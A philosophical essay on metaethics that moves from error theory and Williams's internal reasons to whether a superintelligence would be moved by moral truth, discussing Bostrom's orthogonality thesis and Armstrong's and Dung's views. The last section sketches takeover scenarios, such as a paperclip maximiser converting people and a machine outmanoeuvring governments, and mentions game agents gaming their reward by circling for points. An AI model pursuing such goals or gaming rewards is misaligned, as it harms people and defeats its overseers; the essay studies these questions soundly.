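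That theorist would have to explain why morality can't have a function too. Zhou and Borchert point to David Copp, a realist who regards morality as a system that helps people cope with the problems of living together. If a function is enough to give us real reasons for belief, it might also give us real moral reasons, and then moral judgments would not be mistaken in the way the error theorist claims.

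Christopher Cowie accepts categorical reasons for belief but tries to exclude moral ones. He thinks that categorical reasons are suspect in general, but that denying reasons for belief is self-defeating, which gives us a special justification for accepting them that we lack for moral reasons. He compares reasons for belief to numbers, which some philosophers accept, despite their distrust of abstract objects, because science can't do without them.

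Zhou and Borchert answer with a story about Alice, who rejects both ghosts and ghouls because she thinks nothing spooky exists. If science then shows that ghosts exist, she can no longer reject ghouls for that reason. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out all categorical reasons on principle. But Alice can still ask what ghouls would explain, and an error theorist can ask the same about moral reasons. Cowie has since suggested relying on such arguments. Zhou and Borchert think these arguments fail for similar reasons, though the story alone does not show this. Cowie would still need an answer to Morton and Sampson, who deny that we should reject things merely because we can explain our beliefs without them.

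Bart Streumer accepts the comparison between the two kinds of reasons and denies that either kind exists. If his theory is true, there is no reason to believe it. Zhou and Borchert concede that this is not strictly self-contradictory, since a theory could be true even if nobody had a reason to accept it. But the theory also implies that a woman looking at her hands has no reason to believe that she has hands. They think it more sensible to suspect a mistake somewhere in Streumer's reasoning than to accept this, just as someone hearing Zeno's proofs that nothing moves can reject them before finding the flaw.

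Streumer replies that his theory predicts such resistance, because nobody can believe the theory. On his account, people cannot believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Zhou and Borchert describe a student whose professor convinces her that she has no reason for any of her beliefs, but who goes on believing most of them. This seems possible in the ordinary sense of "belief". Streumer can define the word more strictly, but his critics use it in the ordinary sense. People would also resist a theory of this kind if it were false, so their resistance is not much evidence that it is true.

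Khuramy and Schulz (2025), in *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, respond to Zhou and Borchert that such objections will do little to motivate people who already disbelieve in categorical normativity. They are probably right, but most people who have not taken a side think the departure board gives the passenger a reason. An error theorist who wants to persuade them has to account for that reason or show that it is only apparent.

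### Rowland's narrower target

Rowland's solution is to exempt reasons for belief and object only to reasons that come from another person's authority. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls these second-personal reasons. His example is someone standing on another person's foot. She has a reason to move because pain is bad, and this reason would hold even if nobody had the right to complain. She also has a second-personal reason, because the other person has the authority to demand that she move.

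Rowland argues that moral wrongness requires second-personal reasons. Wrong acts typically deserve blame, and to blame someone is to think that somebody could legitimately have demanded that they act otherwise. Reasons for belief are different, because evidence that dinosaurs once roamed the earth is a reason to believe that they did even if nobody has the authority to demand that we believe it.

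If second-personal moral reasons exist, people can create and cancel reasons at will. Someone who makes a promise acquires an obligation, and the person she made it to can release her by saying so. Hume compared the obligation of promises to the mystery of transubstantiation. Rowland argues that these powers are strange in a way that evidence is not, and that a theory without them is simpler.

Rowland considers an objection about a grocer who raises the price of her avocados. The grocer gives her customers a reason to buy fewer, but nobody thinks this takes a mysterious power. The customers always had a reason to buy fewer avocados if the price went up, and she raised it. Promises may work the same way, if everyone always has a reason to do what they have promised. The power to promise would then be no more mysterious than the grocer's power to raise her prices.

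Even if Rowland can meet this objection, the strategy gives up much of Mackie's position. The pain in the foot may still be a categorical reason to step off it. A callous person could then ignore a reason he has, even though nothing he did would be morally wrong.

### A correct way to live

Olson argues that there can be evidence for a claim without any reason to believe it. If so, perhaps an act can be wrong without there being any reason to avoid it. That would be awkward for an error theorist, who has to deny the wrongness as well as the reason. Accordingly, on one interpretation, Mackie finds it odd that there could be a correct way to live at all. On this view, it would be strange if the world or human nature were *meant* to be one way rather than another, whether or not anyone had a reason to comply.

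The interpretation explains why reasons for belief might escape the objection. Perhaps having a reason to expect rain is simply having evidence that makes rain likely. Someone who agrees that the clouds make rain likely, but calls this a reason to expect sunshine, seems not to understand his own words. But if he calls another person's agony a reason to celebrate, he seems to understand what he is saying, and his mistake is moral. So reasons for belief might reduce to facts about how things are, while moral reasons would need facts about how things are meant to be.

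Mackie's remarks about God provide the main evidence for this reading. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) he suggested that we could understand objective values as "an injection into reality made by a universal spirit". God, unlike a mindless universe, could intend people to live in a certain way. He would have to make certain acts wrong because of what those acts are like, not simply forbid them, since Mackie thought that God's commands create obligations only for people who are already obliged to obey him. It is hard to see how appealing to God would help if the trouble lay only in reasons that are independent of desire, because someone who didn't want what God intended for him could still have such a reason.

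This evidence isn't decisive, because Mackie says in the same book that objective wrongness "gives or constitutes reason for not doing the wrong action", whatever the agent's desires. A realist may also object to the word "meant", which suggests that somebody has a purpose. Parfit can hold that pain is a reason to relieve it without thinking that the universe intends anything.

### Which realists each objection reaches

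The objection to binding reasons assumes that moral facts entail irreducible reasons, a claim that not all realists accept. But it avoids the most doubtful assumptions of the motivational version. It doesn't require a necessary connection between moral judgement and motive, so an amoralist is no counterexample to it, and it doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation.

| Kind of realism | Guaranteed motives | Reasons that bind everyone | A correct way to live |
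|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's Form of the Good, as Mackie describes it | Objection applies | Objection applies | Objection applies |
| Parfit's reasons, which may leave people cold | Does not apply | Objection applies | Applies if such reasons imply that things are meant to be a certain way |
| Brink's requirements, which guarantee neither motives nor reasons | Does not apply | Does not apply | Objection applies |
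| Townend's goodness without reasons or obligations | Applies only if knowing the good must move people | Does not apply | Applies only if goodness implies a correct way to live |

Brink avoids the objection to binding reasons by holding that moral requirements apply to people whatever they want, but give someone a reason to comply only if complying serves that person's desires or interests. Mackie found it odd to call one act right and another wrong, and then add that it is entirely up to you which you prefer. Brink can answer that it isn't up to you which act is *required*. The drawback of his view is that a villain may have no reason to do what morality requires, if doing it serves none of his desires or interests.

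Parfit holds that a villain has a reason to stop even if moral facts do not move him. He therefore cannot answer the objection by saying that he never expected moral facts to move everyone, since that rejects only the motivation claim and the objection concerns the authority claim. He needs to defend the claim that the villain has a reason, and he can do so by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief. A conspiracy theorist unmoved by excellent evidence still seems to have a reason to change his mind, so an unmoved villain may likewise have a reason to stop. Reasons internalists would reply that the villain has no such reason if no amount of sound deliberation could move him. They need a theory of what reasons are to defend that reply, because the strangeness of moral facts does not establish it.

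## Whether a reason must be able to move the agent who has it

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979, though usually dated to 1980), Bernard Williams supplied the theory that reasons internalists need. He argued that a person has a reason to act only if the act connects with something that person already cares about. If he was right, reasons and motives cannot be completely independent, and a realist who accepts the authority claim must also accept some claim about motives.

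How strong a claim depends on the kind of internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates "actual" versions, on which anyone who has a reason is already somewhat motivated, from "counterfactual" ones, on which that person would be motivated under suitable conditions. An actual version, combined with the authority claim, would give a motive to everyone who has a duty. It would give one to Carol, the cousin who has forgotten that she promised to visit her aunt, and she plainly has none. Williams's version is counterfactual. Let D(a, φ) mean that sound deliberation could move *a* to do φ:

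Authority: O(a, φ) → R(a, φ)

Reasons internalism: R(a, φ) → D(a, φ)

So: O(a, φ) → D(a, φ)

The conclusion is weaker than the motivation claim, because it allows that someone may grasp a duty, deliberate badly about it or not at all, and stay unmoved. It implies only that sound deliberation could move anyone under a moral requirement, at least to some degree. A realist who wants morality to bind everyone may still find that hard to accept.

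### What counts as deliberation

Williams begins with a crude model, on which a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires, and then revises it. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle he thinks is gin contains petrol. His belief would explain why he drank it, but Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it. So desires that rest on false beliefs give no reasons. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If Carol cares about keeping her word, she has a reason to visit her aunt, because she would want to go if she remembered her promise.

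He also takes a broad view of the "motivational set" from which a person deliberates. It includes loyalties, long-term projects, emotional habits and dispositions to value things, as well as ordinary desires, and none of these has to be selfish.

Deliberation involves more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would be entertaining. Someone with two conflicting aims can work out whether to pursue one before the other, or which matters more to her. Imagination can also add or remove desires. A man who longs to live in the country might picture a wet February there and lose the longing. A selfish man might come to want to help a neighbour after picturing the neighbour's life in enough detail.

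All these processes start from something the person already cares about. The dispute is over whether rational deliberation could ever start anywhere else.

### The argument against external reasons

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he should join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Nothing he cares about would lead him, however well he deliberated, to enlist. If his family said that there was a reason for him to enlist, learning this about Owen would not make them take it back. Williams calls what they mean an *external* reason, and argues against such reasons roughly as follows:

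1. If something is a reason for acting, someone must be able to act for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain the act.
2. Only what motivates people can explain what they intentionally do. An external reason exists whether or not it motivates anyone, so its existence alone explains nothing that Owen does.
3. If Owen did enlist for the sake of family tradition, the explanation would be that he had come to believe that the tradition was a reason to enlist.
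4. Believers in external reasons must hold that he could come to believe this, and so acquire the motive, by considering the matter correctly.
5. To consider the matter correctly is to deliberate rationally. So if there is an external reason for Owen to enlist, rational deliberation would lead him to want to, whatever he wanted at the start.
6. But rational deliberation works from existing motives, and none of Owen's leads to the army.
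7. So there is no external reason for Owen to enlist.

Since nothing here depends on the army, Williams finds it very plausible that all claims about external reasons are false.

A critic might say that rational people are already disposed to do whatever they believe there is reason to do, so a new belief about reasons would be enough to move Owen. Williams thinks this still leaves unexplained what Owen would believe in believing that there was a reason. The only content Williams can find for that belief is that rational deliberation would move Owen.

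The argument depends mostly on its sixth step. Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, observes that whether a belief can produce a wholly new desire is a question about psychological causes, which reflection on the concept of a reason cannot settle. Williams could accept this, because he never denied that people acquire new motives in many ways. He doubted that acquiring a motive counts as *reasoning* when the new motive bears no rational relation to the person's earlier ones. Finlay imagines Annie, who wants to jump off a cliff whenever she thinks of horses. The thought causes her desire but gives her no reason to jump. Anyone who believes in external reasons has to explain how Owen's change of heart would differ from the onset of Annie's desire.

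They can model reasons for action on reasons for belief. A juror who notices that a witness has contradicted himself can rationally stop trusting him without any prior wish to distrust him. If people can recognise reasons for action in the same way, rational deliberation need not start from existing motives, and the sixth step is false. Williams holds that the burden of proof lies with the critic who wants to give external reasons a large role. That critic does have something to explain, but Williams's argument does not show that no explanation is possible.

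### The medicine and the husband

Williams considers a person who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in staying healthy. When we insist that he has a reason to take it, we may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well. Williams says that if he doesn't, and his indifference rests on no false belief and no deliberation would end it, then he has no internal reason to take the medicine. He adds that these assumptions are strong and we seldom know them to be true.

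Internalism threatens prudence as well as morality. The encyclopedia entry *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) contrasts Williams with Sidgwick, who thought that reason requires people to value all times equally. For Williams, someone has a reason to weigh the distant future as heavily as the near future only if he happens to have a prudential character.

Some philosophers who doubt that everyone has reason to be moral still reject this result. According to Parfit, they think the patient has reasons to *care* about his future, and that his failure to care cannot remove those reasons. The argument is attractive because indifference to evidence doesn't remove a reason to believe something. But it assumes that some reasons to care don't depend on what a person already cares about, and Williams would question those reasons too.

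The moral case is a man who maltreats his wife and would go on doing so after any amount of informed and rational deliberation. In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1995), Williams is willing to call him "ungrateful, inconsiderate, hard, sexist, nasty, selfish, brutal". He declines to add that the man has a reason to be nicer, and asks how saying so would differ from saying, for example, that it would be better if he were.

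Kiesewetter, quoted in Ventham's *Morality without Categoricity* (2023), calls it "blatantly incoherent" to criticise people while accepting that they had sufficient reason for what they did. Ventham replies that we criticise paintings for being boring and storms for damaging trees, though neither had a reason to be otherwise. The comparison helps little with the husband, because we hold him responsible in a way we don't hold a storm responsible. Her better reply is that the harshest things people say about such a man concern what he cares about. "Callous" and "selfish" describe his desires, and they are accurate whether or not he has a reason to change.

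The internalist must give up the complaint that the husband is ignoring a reason he has. According to Finlay, the loss of such ordinary judgements is the main objection to Williams. He adds that everyday judgements also count against treating every strong desire as a source of reasons. When another driver cuts Jill off, she may admit to a powerful urge to ram his car but deny that she has any reason to do it. Williams can explain some of our talk about reasons as bluff, but the more of it he explains this way, the further his theory moves from the concept people use.

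### Three claims that cannot all be true

Let φ stand for refraining from cruelty. The conflict is between these claims:

*Universal reasons.* Every possible agent has a reason to refrain from cruelty, whatever it wants: □ ∀a R(a, φ)

*Reasons internalism.* An agent has that reason only if sound deliberation could move it to refrain: □ ∀a [ R(a, φ) → D(a, φ) ]

*The unreachable agent.* There could be an agent whom no sound deliberation would move to refrain: ◇ ∃a ¬D(a, φ)

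It cannot all be true that reasons are universal, that reasons internalism is correct, and that an unreachable agent is possible. If reasons are universal, even an agent that sound deliberation could not move to refrain has a reason to refrain. But if reasons internalism is correct, that agent has no reason to refrain. Accepting any two of these claims therefore means rejecting the third.

The authority claim is that agents who are under a moral requirement have a reason to comply. The claim about universal reasons is stronger because it adds that the requirement applies to every agent. A philosopher can therefore reject the second claim by denying either that the requirement gives agents a reason or that it applies to everyone.

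Brink takes the first course, as Foot did in 1972. Ventham takes the second. She believes in objective moral standards but thinks that people with no moral desires are under no moral obligation, and compares them to very young children. The comparison seems weak. We excuse a toddler for hitting people because he barely understands what he is doing and can hardly control it, whereas the husband may understand his wife's misery perfectly well.

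Parfit and T. M. Scanlon both reject reasons internalism. In his *Précis of What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon takes the idea of a reason as primitive and argues that desires almost never provide reasons for action.

| Who | Claim rejected | What follows for the husband, if reflection on his existing motives would never move him |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Universal reasons | He is brutal, but has no reason to be nicer |
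| Foot in 1972, Brink | Universal reasons | Morality requires him to be nicer, though he may have no reason to comply |
| Ventham | Universal reasons | He falls short of a moral standard, but has no obligation if he has no moral desires |
| Joyce | Universal reasons | He has no moral obligation, because nobody has any |
| Parfit, Scanlon | Reasons internalism | He has a reason, and his indifference does not remove it |
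| Korsgaard, Smith | The unreachable agent | He has a reason, and would respond to it if he were fully rational |

### What "rational" includes

Korsgaard requires that a reason be able to move people *insofar as they are rational*. This sounds like Williams's principle, but it leaves open how much rationality includes. On a thin or "procedural" view, a rational person gets the facts right, reasons validly and keeps his aims consistent. On a thick or "substantive" view, he must also have certain concerns, perhaps for his own future or for other people.

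Suppose the husband has no false beliefs and his aims fit together. He vividly imagines his wife's unhappiness, and it does not move him. On a thin view of deliberation, he may have made no mistake, in which case reasons internalism implies that he has no reason to stop. On a thick view, his indifference is a failure of rationality, so he may have a reason. The three claims therefore conflict only if "sound deliberation" means the same in each. It is consistent to hold that reasons are universal, that internalism is true of thick deliberation, and that thin deliberation could leave an agent unmoved.

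Even Parfit could accept Korsgaard's requirement if being rational includes recognising what reasons there are. He holds that fully rational people would always do what they had concluded they had most reason to do, so on this view of rationality every reason would move people in so far as they are rational. But the requirement would then not rule out any supposed reason. We would have to know whether the husband has a reason to be nicer before we could say whether his indifference was irrational, so we could not use his rationality to find out whether he has the reason.

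Finlay has a similar complaint about both sides. If "rational" just means "following the rules of logic" or "having such-and-such aims", anyone can ask why it matters to be rational. If it means responding to the reasons that matter, an appeal to rationality cannot explain why those reasons matter.

What the husband would do if he were rational may also differ from what he is able to do, just as a man who can't swim would cross a river if he could, but still can't cross it. Williams asks whether there is a route from the husband's present motives to being moved by the reason. On Korsgaard's wording, the question is what would move him insofar as he was rational, and that may have an answer even if he can never become more rational than he is. The difference matters most for an agent, human or artificial, whose makeup gives it no way of acquiring the missing concern.

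So a philosopher who calls the husband irrational must argue that rationality includes concern for others, without assuming that the husband has a reason to be concerned.

### Smith's convergence claim

Michael Smith tried to provide one in *The Moral Problem*, where he also argued that a good person's motives follow her moral judgements. His account of reasons there starts from desires that are immune to what he calls reasoned criticism. As he explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), such desires would belong to someone who was free of ignorance and error about means and ends, who had vividly imagined the outcomes, and whose desires were suitably general and formed a coherent, unified set.

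Two people could pass all these tests and still want different things. To stop reasons from depending on personal quirks, Smith added that something is desirable only if everyone who passed the tests would want it. He meant every *possible* being. If all actual people happened to agree in wanting as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would still be an accident, since other creatures might have agreed on something else. In symbols, with C(a) for "*a*'s desires and beliefs about means are immune to reasoned criticism" and W(a, p) for "*a* wants p for its own sake":

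Desirable(p) ↔ □ ∀a [ C(a) → W(a, p) ]

If everyone whose desires were immune to criticism would want to avoid cruelty, then the husband has a reason to avoid it whatever he now wants, because he would want to avoid it too if his desires were immune to criticism. Smith can then accept both universal reasons and Korsgaard's requirement, but only if there would be such agreement.

In 1994 he was optimistic that moral arguments would improve as religious influence declined and people became better at critical thinking. He thought people's beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and that their desires would too, since coherence requires people to want what they believe desirable. In 2024 he called this attempt to vindicate morality "a failure".

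Smith illustrates this with two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each revises his principles and his judgements about cases until they fit together, and each takes full account of the other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian. Shcanlon ends up with a theory on which some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. To decide which of them is an ideal reasoner, we would have to know which one began from credible premises. We can't define credible premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the theory was supposed to define that truth by what ideal reasoners agree on. Smith once blamed group-think or intellectual arrogance when reasoners failed to converge. He now accepts that he could not identify either without first assuming which side was right.

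If morality requires all ideal reasoners to agree, and nobody can show that they would, the theory begins to look like an argument for error theory. Smith says he is not surprised that some people have read his old arguments that way.

Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, gets its nourishment at its host's expense. Smith thinks agents are also such a kind, and that an ideal agent *robustly* does what it has most reason to do, meaning it would do so in a wide range of circumstances and not by luck.

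If an ideal agent needed only coherent desires, accurate beliefs about means, and self-control, its success would be fragile. Its present desires might lead it to damage abilities it will need later, and agents with different desires might interfere with it. It would do better if all ideal agents wanted everyone to have the capacities to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. Smith concludes that these two desires are part of being an ideal agent. Everyone has the reasons that come from them, including people who lack the desires. Ideal agents may otherwise want anything, so this convergence is much more limited than the one he hoped for in 1994.

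On this theory, the husband has a reason to stop because he interferes with his wife's attempts to live as she wants. He might never discover this reason by reflecting on his existing aims, but Smith would count his indifference as a fault in him as an agent.

Smith claims only that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, and leaves for another occasion the argument that it is the best there is. The comparison with parasites also raises a doubt. A tapeworm that drains its host very efficiently is an excellent parasite, but this does not seem to give it, or anyone, a reason to be one. The husband may likewise agree that he is a poor specimen of an agent and ask why he should improve. Smith might correctly answer that nobody who asks such questions can opt out of being an agent, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to be a good one. An agent powerful enough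 to keep others from interfering would also gain less from their goodwill than Smith's argument suggests, although its success would depend on staying that powerful.

### Leverage and truth

Parfit denies that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. Williams had asked what leverage external reasons would have on a fanatical Nazi. He found it hard to resist Nietzsche's suspicion that philosophers want to do more than call such people vile, and dream of words that could get inside them and compel them. Parfit grants that Williams "has a real target here", since many philosophers have hoped for moral truths that could not fail to motivate us. But he thinks it is a mistake to expect this of ethics, where our aim is "not influence, but truth."

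This is the right answer to the question about leverage. A patient's refusal to listen doesn't make a doctor's diagnosis false. Williams himself calls the husband brutal without expecting that to reform him, so he can hardly object that a claim about the husband's reasons wouldn't reform him either.

But Williams also asked what that claim would add to saying that it would be better if the husband behaved differently. Parfit answers that it adds that the husband has reasons to behave differently. He suspects Williams of assuming that "he has a reason" simply *means* "he would be motivated if he deliberated rationally". On that assumption, it would be hard to see what anyone could mean by saying that a man whom deliberation would never move has a reason. But an internalist can hold that a man has a reason only if he would be motivated if he deliberated rationally, without holding that the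 two statements mean the same, and she will then understand Parfit's claim about the husband and think it false.

Parfit thus shows that the claim makes sense to anyone who has not already accepted the internalist definition, but he doesn't show that it is true. On that point his reply does restate the disagreement, because Williams doubts that there are truths of this kind, and saying that one is aiming at them assumes that there are. Parfit has the same disagreement with Mackie, whom he accuses of mistaking normativity for a motivating force.

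Owen Wingrave's family could also say that they are aiming at truth and not at influence. Most people who think that the wife's unhappiness is a reason for her husband to change would not think that a line of dead soldiers in the family is a reason for Owen to enlist, but Parfit's reply does not help them tell the two claims apart. Internalists do have a test, which Finlay counts as an apparent advantage of their view, but both claims fail it. Parfit has to rely on judgements about particular cases. The judgement about the husband is strong, perhaps stronger than any premise in Williams's argument, and a realist can reasonably keep it while admitting that she has no general account of what makes it true.

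### Reasons that exist and reasons that matter

Finlay holds that every reason is relative to some end, and he thinks Parfit and Williams overlook an ambiguity. "There is a reason for him to do it" may mean only that there is a reason relative to some end, or also that the reason *matters*. A chess player's reason to protect her queen exists relative to the end of winning, but it stops mattering to her if she no longer cares about the game. On Finlay's view, moral reasons work the same way. The husband has a reason to be nicer, relative to moral ends such as other people's welfare, and he has it whatever he wants. So Parfit is right that external moral reasons exist. But if the husband has no moral concerns, these reasons do not matter to him, and Finlay thinks Williams is right about that.

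Finlay argues that to say something matters is always to say that it matters to someone. If you have poisoned your neighbour's dog, your reasons for hiding it matter to you and not to your neighbour. If a friend in despair has stopped caring about his own life, his reasons to go on living may matter to you and not to him. Likewise, the husband's moral reasons matter to us even if they don't matter to him, so we may properly say that he is flouting important reasons. Finlay thinks Williams was wrong to speak as though only the husband's concerns could settle what is important.

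The ambiguity would also explain why philosophers with similar doubts have denied such different things. Foot accepted the moral "oughts" but denied the corresponding reasons, which Williams also denied. Mackie allowed that institutions such as chess and morality produce reasons of a sort, but denied that they produce objective requirements. Finlay suggests that all three were trying to express the same thought, and that each new word turned out to be ambiguous in the same way as the last.

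A reviewer of Finlay's paper objected that the theory gives people far too many reasons. If two sadists agree that Hitler had a reason to order the Holocaust because it caused so much pain, the theory implies that what they say is true, relative to the end of causing pain. Finlay accepts this but replies that we can't repeat their words without seeming to endorse their end, much as you can't report someone's statement about himself by repeating the word "I". We can say only that the Holocaust served the end of causing suffering, which nobody disputes.

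That answer makes the sadists' statement harmless by removing nearly everything people expect of a reason, and it removes as much from moral reasons. On Finlay's theory, the husband's reason to be nicer differs from the sadists' reason only in its end and in who cares about that end. It has the "merely formal" normativity of a rule of chess. The authority claim, as Parfit understands it, also requires that the wife's misery count in favour of the husband's stopping in a way that should matter to *him*.

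If we replace "reason" with "reason that matters to the agent" in the three conflicting claims, the conflict comes back, and Finlay sides with Williams. He expects Parfit's supporters to protest, and says that they are expressing a "futile hope" for some way to persuade every villain, or at least for every villain to have missed an important truth. Parfit has already given up hope of persuading every villain, but he still believes that every villain has missed an important truth. Finlay says that he has only sketched his account of importance, not argued for it.

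## Whether a superintelligence would be moved by moral truth

If every villain has missed an important truth, as Parfit believes, we might expect better of a mind that misses very little. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms human beings in almost every area of thought that matters to us. Ethics is presumably one of those areas, so some people expect a superintelligence to behave well even if nobody has designed it to. Their reasoning needs four premises:

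*Truth.* There are objective truths about what a superintelligence morally ought to do.

*Knowledge.* A superintelligence would know these truths.

*Motive.* Necessarily, when an agent knows that it morally ought to do something, this knowledge moves it, at least somewhat, to do it.

*Strength.* In a superintelligence, this motive would prevail over all others.

So a superintelligence would do what it morally ought to do.

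*Motive* is the motivation claim. The argument needs *Strength* as well, because the motivation claim guarantees only some motive, which others may outweigh. With *s* for the superintelligence, the last three premises form a chain:

Knowledge: O(s, φ) → G(s, φ)

Motive: G(s, φ) → M(s, φ)

Strength: M(s, φ) → s does φ

Bostrom does not expect a superintelligence to be moved by moral truth. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals might be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual illustration is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

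### Why the authority claim is not enough

A realist who doubts *Motive* might try replacing it with the authority claim. It would then follow that the superintelligence has a reason to spare us, and it would probably know this. But we couldn't infer what it will do.

To reach the conclusion, the realist has to add that a superintelligence does whatever it believes it has most reason to do. Parfit holds this about *fully rational* people, but full rationality in his sense includes responding to one's beliefs about reasons. We can't assume that a machine is rational in this way just because it is good at engineering and writes excellent ethics papers. The added premise is also a claim about what motivates the machine, so it reintroduces a version of the motivation claim.

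Reasons internalism, which ties reasons to possible motives, gives the realist little help. It would let them infer that sound deliberation *could* move the superintelligence, but not that the superintelligence will deliberate soundly. An opponent who thinks no deliberation would move a paperclip maximiser can use the same principle to conclude that it has no reason to stop making paperclips.

### How much has to be true

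In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) calls the required combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The views are that an objective morality exists (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that this knowledge would compel such an agent to act on it (a strong form of internalism). Häggström calls the second view "cognitivism", though philosophers normally use that word for the view that moral judgements can be true or false. He is sceptical of the combination, and remarks on how benign the universe would be if the laws of nature guaranteed that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would strive against the objectively bad.

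None of these views is unusual. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism, so at least 6% must have favoured both. If the two opinions were unrelated, we would expect about 27% to favour both, but Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower than that. Many internalists also accept only a defeasible or conditional version of internalism, and a superintelligence might be an exception to it.

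Even if the whole Tall Order held, people might not survive. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point, in his book, that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to arrange matter for this purpose.

### The case for the argument

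There is a good case for *Knowledge*. An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and it would know that nobody can be a married bachelor. It could not discover these truths by observation alone. A realist may say that if reasoning can reveal them, it can reveal moral truths too. Maria Sekatskaya (2026) makes a similar comparison in *Against Coercion*, noting that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem will all reach the same result. She thinks that moral realism would give people and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing about values, but not certainty, because how anyone discovers moral truths is still an open question.

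Her caution is justified. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but Smith's imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, have no such check on their moral views, which are each coherent but conflict with each other. Greater intelligence would help a superintelligence remove contradictions from its moral views, but a false moral theory need not contain any. A superintelligence that began with false moral assumptions might therefore work them into a perfectly coherent system.

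Defenders of the argument can use one of Parfit's own examples to support *Motive*. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Defenders argue that a sufficiently clever man would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would start to care about Tuesdays. A sufficiently clever machine, they say, would likewise realise that paperclips are not worth pursuing. They add that people have resisted many of their evolved impulses by thinking about them, so a machine could resist the goal its designers gave it.

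But the man in the example already knows that pain on Tuesdays hurts as much as pain on other days. Parfit can therefore use him to argue that a preference may be irrational even if it rests on no factual mistake. Bostrom, who mentions the same man, takes no position on whether the indifference is irrational. He says only that it is not necessarily *unintelligent*, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The man could be very good at all of these and use them to make his pain fall on Tuesdays.

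Defenders can also fairly object that the ease of imagining a brilliant paperclip maximiser is weak evidence about what a real superintelligence would be like. We can just as easily imagine a brilliant mind that rejects the theory of evolution, but we would still expect a brilliant mind to accept it.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, however. He adds in a note that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we chose. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not impossibly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. (An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay clever for long.)

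Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must claim that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. It would follow that a human society could not build such an algorithm even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. For the incentive, Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being who will reward the society if it designs the algorithm and destroy the society if it fails. The being also promises never to use the algorithm, so the designers need have no moral scruples.

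This makes the denial look extreme, but Armstrong sets moral realism aside as too contentious. Someone who accepts the argument from moral truth could answer that the society might succeed by building an algorithm that never learns any ethics, but not if it also had to give the algorithm full moral knowledge. This seems to be the only available answer, and it makes *Knowledge* harder to defend because it admits that a system can be extremely effective without knowing the moral truths.

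*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Armstrong's wording more naturally suggests a different claim, that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have any one set of motivations as any other. That claim would be much harder to defend. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence depend on each other. If so, most systems that became superintelligent might also become morally competent, even if a few did not. Dung points out that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though it would make the thesis much less alarming.

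*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It traces this assumption to classical decision theory, which represents an agent's knowledge and values as independent variables. But paperclip scenarios don't need the separation to be absolute. Bostrom already allows that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complex goal, and the scenarios require only that one dangerous combination of intelligence and values be possible and not too unlikely.

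Dung finds some evidence of independence in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Programmers can use this method to make a system excellent at earning almost any reward they specify, even a silly one. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to score points by going round in circles forever, and they do so very competently. Dung leaves open whether programmers could also train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with almost any reward. Also, a system trained only on a video game has never encountered a moral truth, so the example can't show how a system that had encountered one would behave.

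### Intelligence without moral understanding

If the Humean theory of motivation is true, *Motive* is false, because the theory implies that moral beliefs motivate no one without an independent desire. Bostrom welcomes the theory's support but does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a very intelligent system might never acquire them.

A superintelligence might work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. It would then know nothing in the ordinary sense, and the motivation claim would not apply to it. This is possible in principle, but less plausible the more capable the system is. A machine that outmanoeuvres governments must keep track of where their armies are, and on the functionalist view that Sekatskaya defends, an internal state that plays the role of a belief *is* a belief, whatever the machine is made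 of. It may be easier to do without human desires than without anything like beliefs. Shang Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, raises a related doubt about Mackie's picture, in which moral properties motivate people and people detect them by a special intuition. It is unclear how this picture would apply to an AI, which may have no conscious intuitions or motivation.

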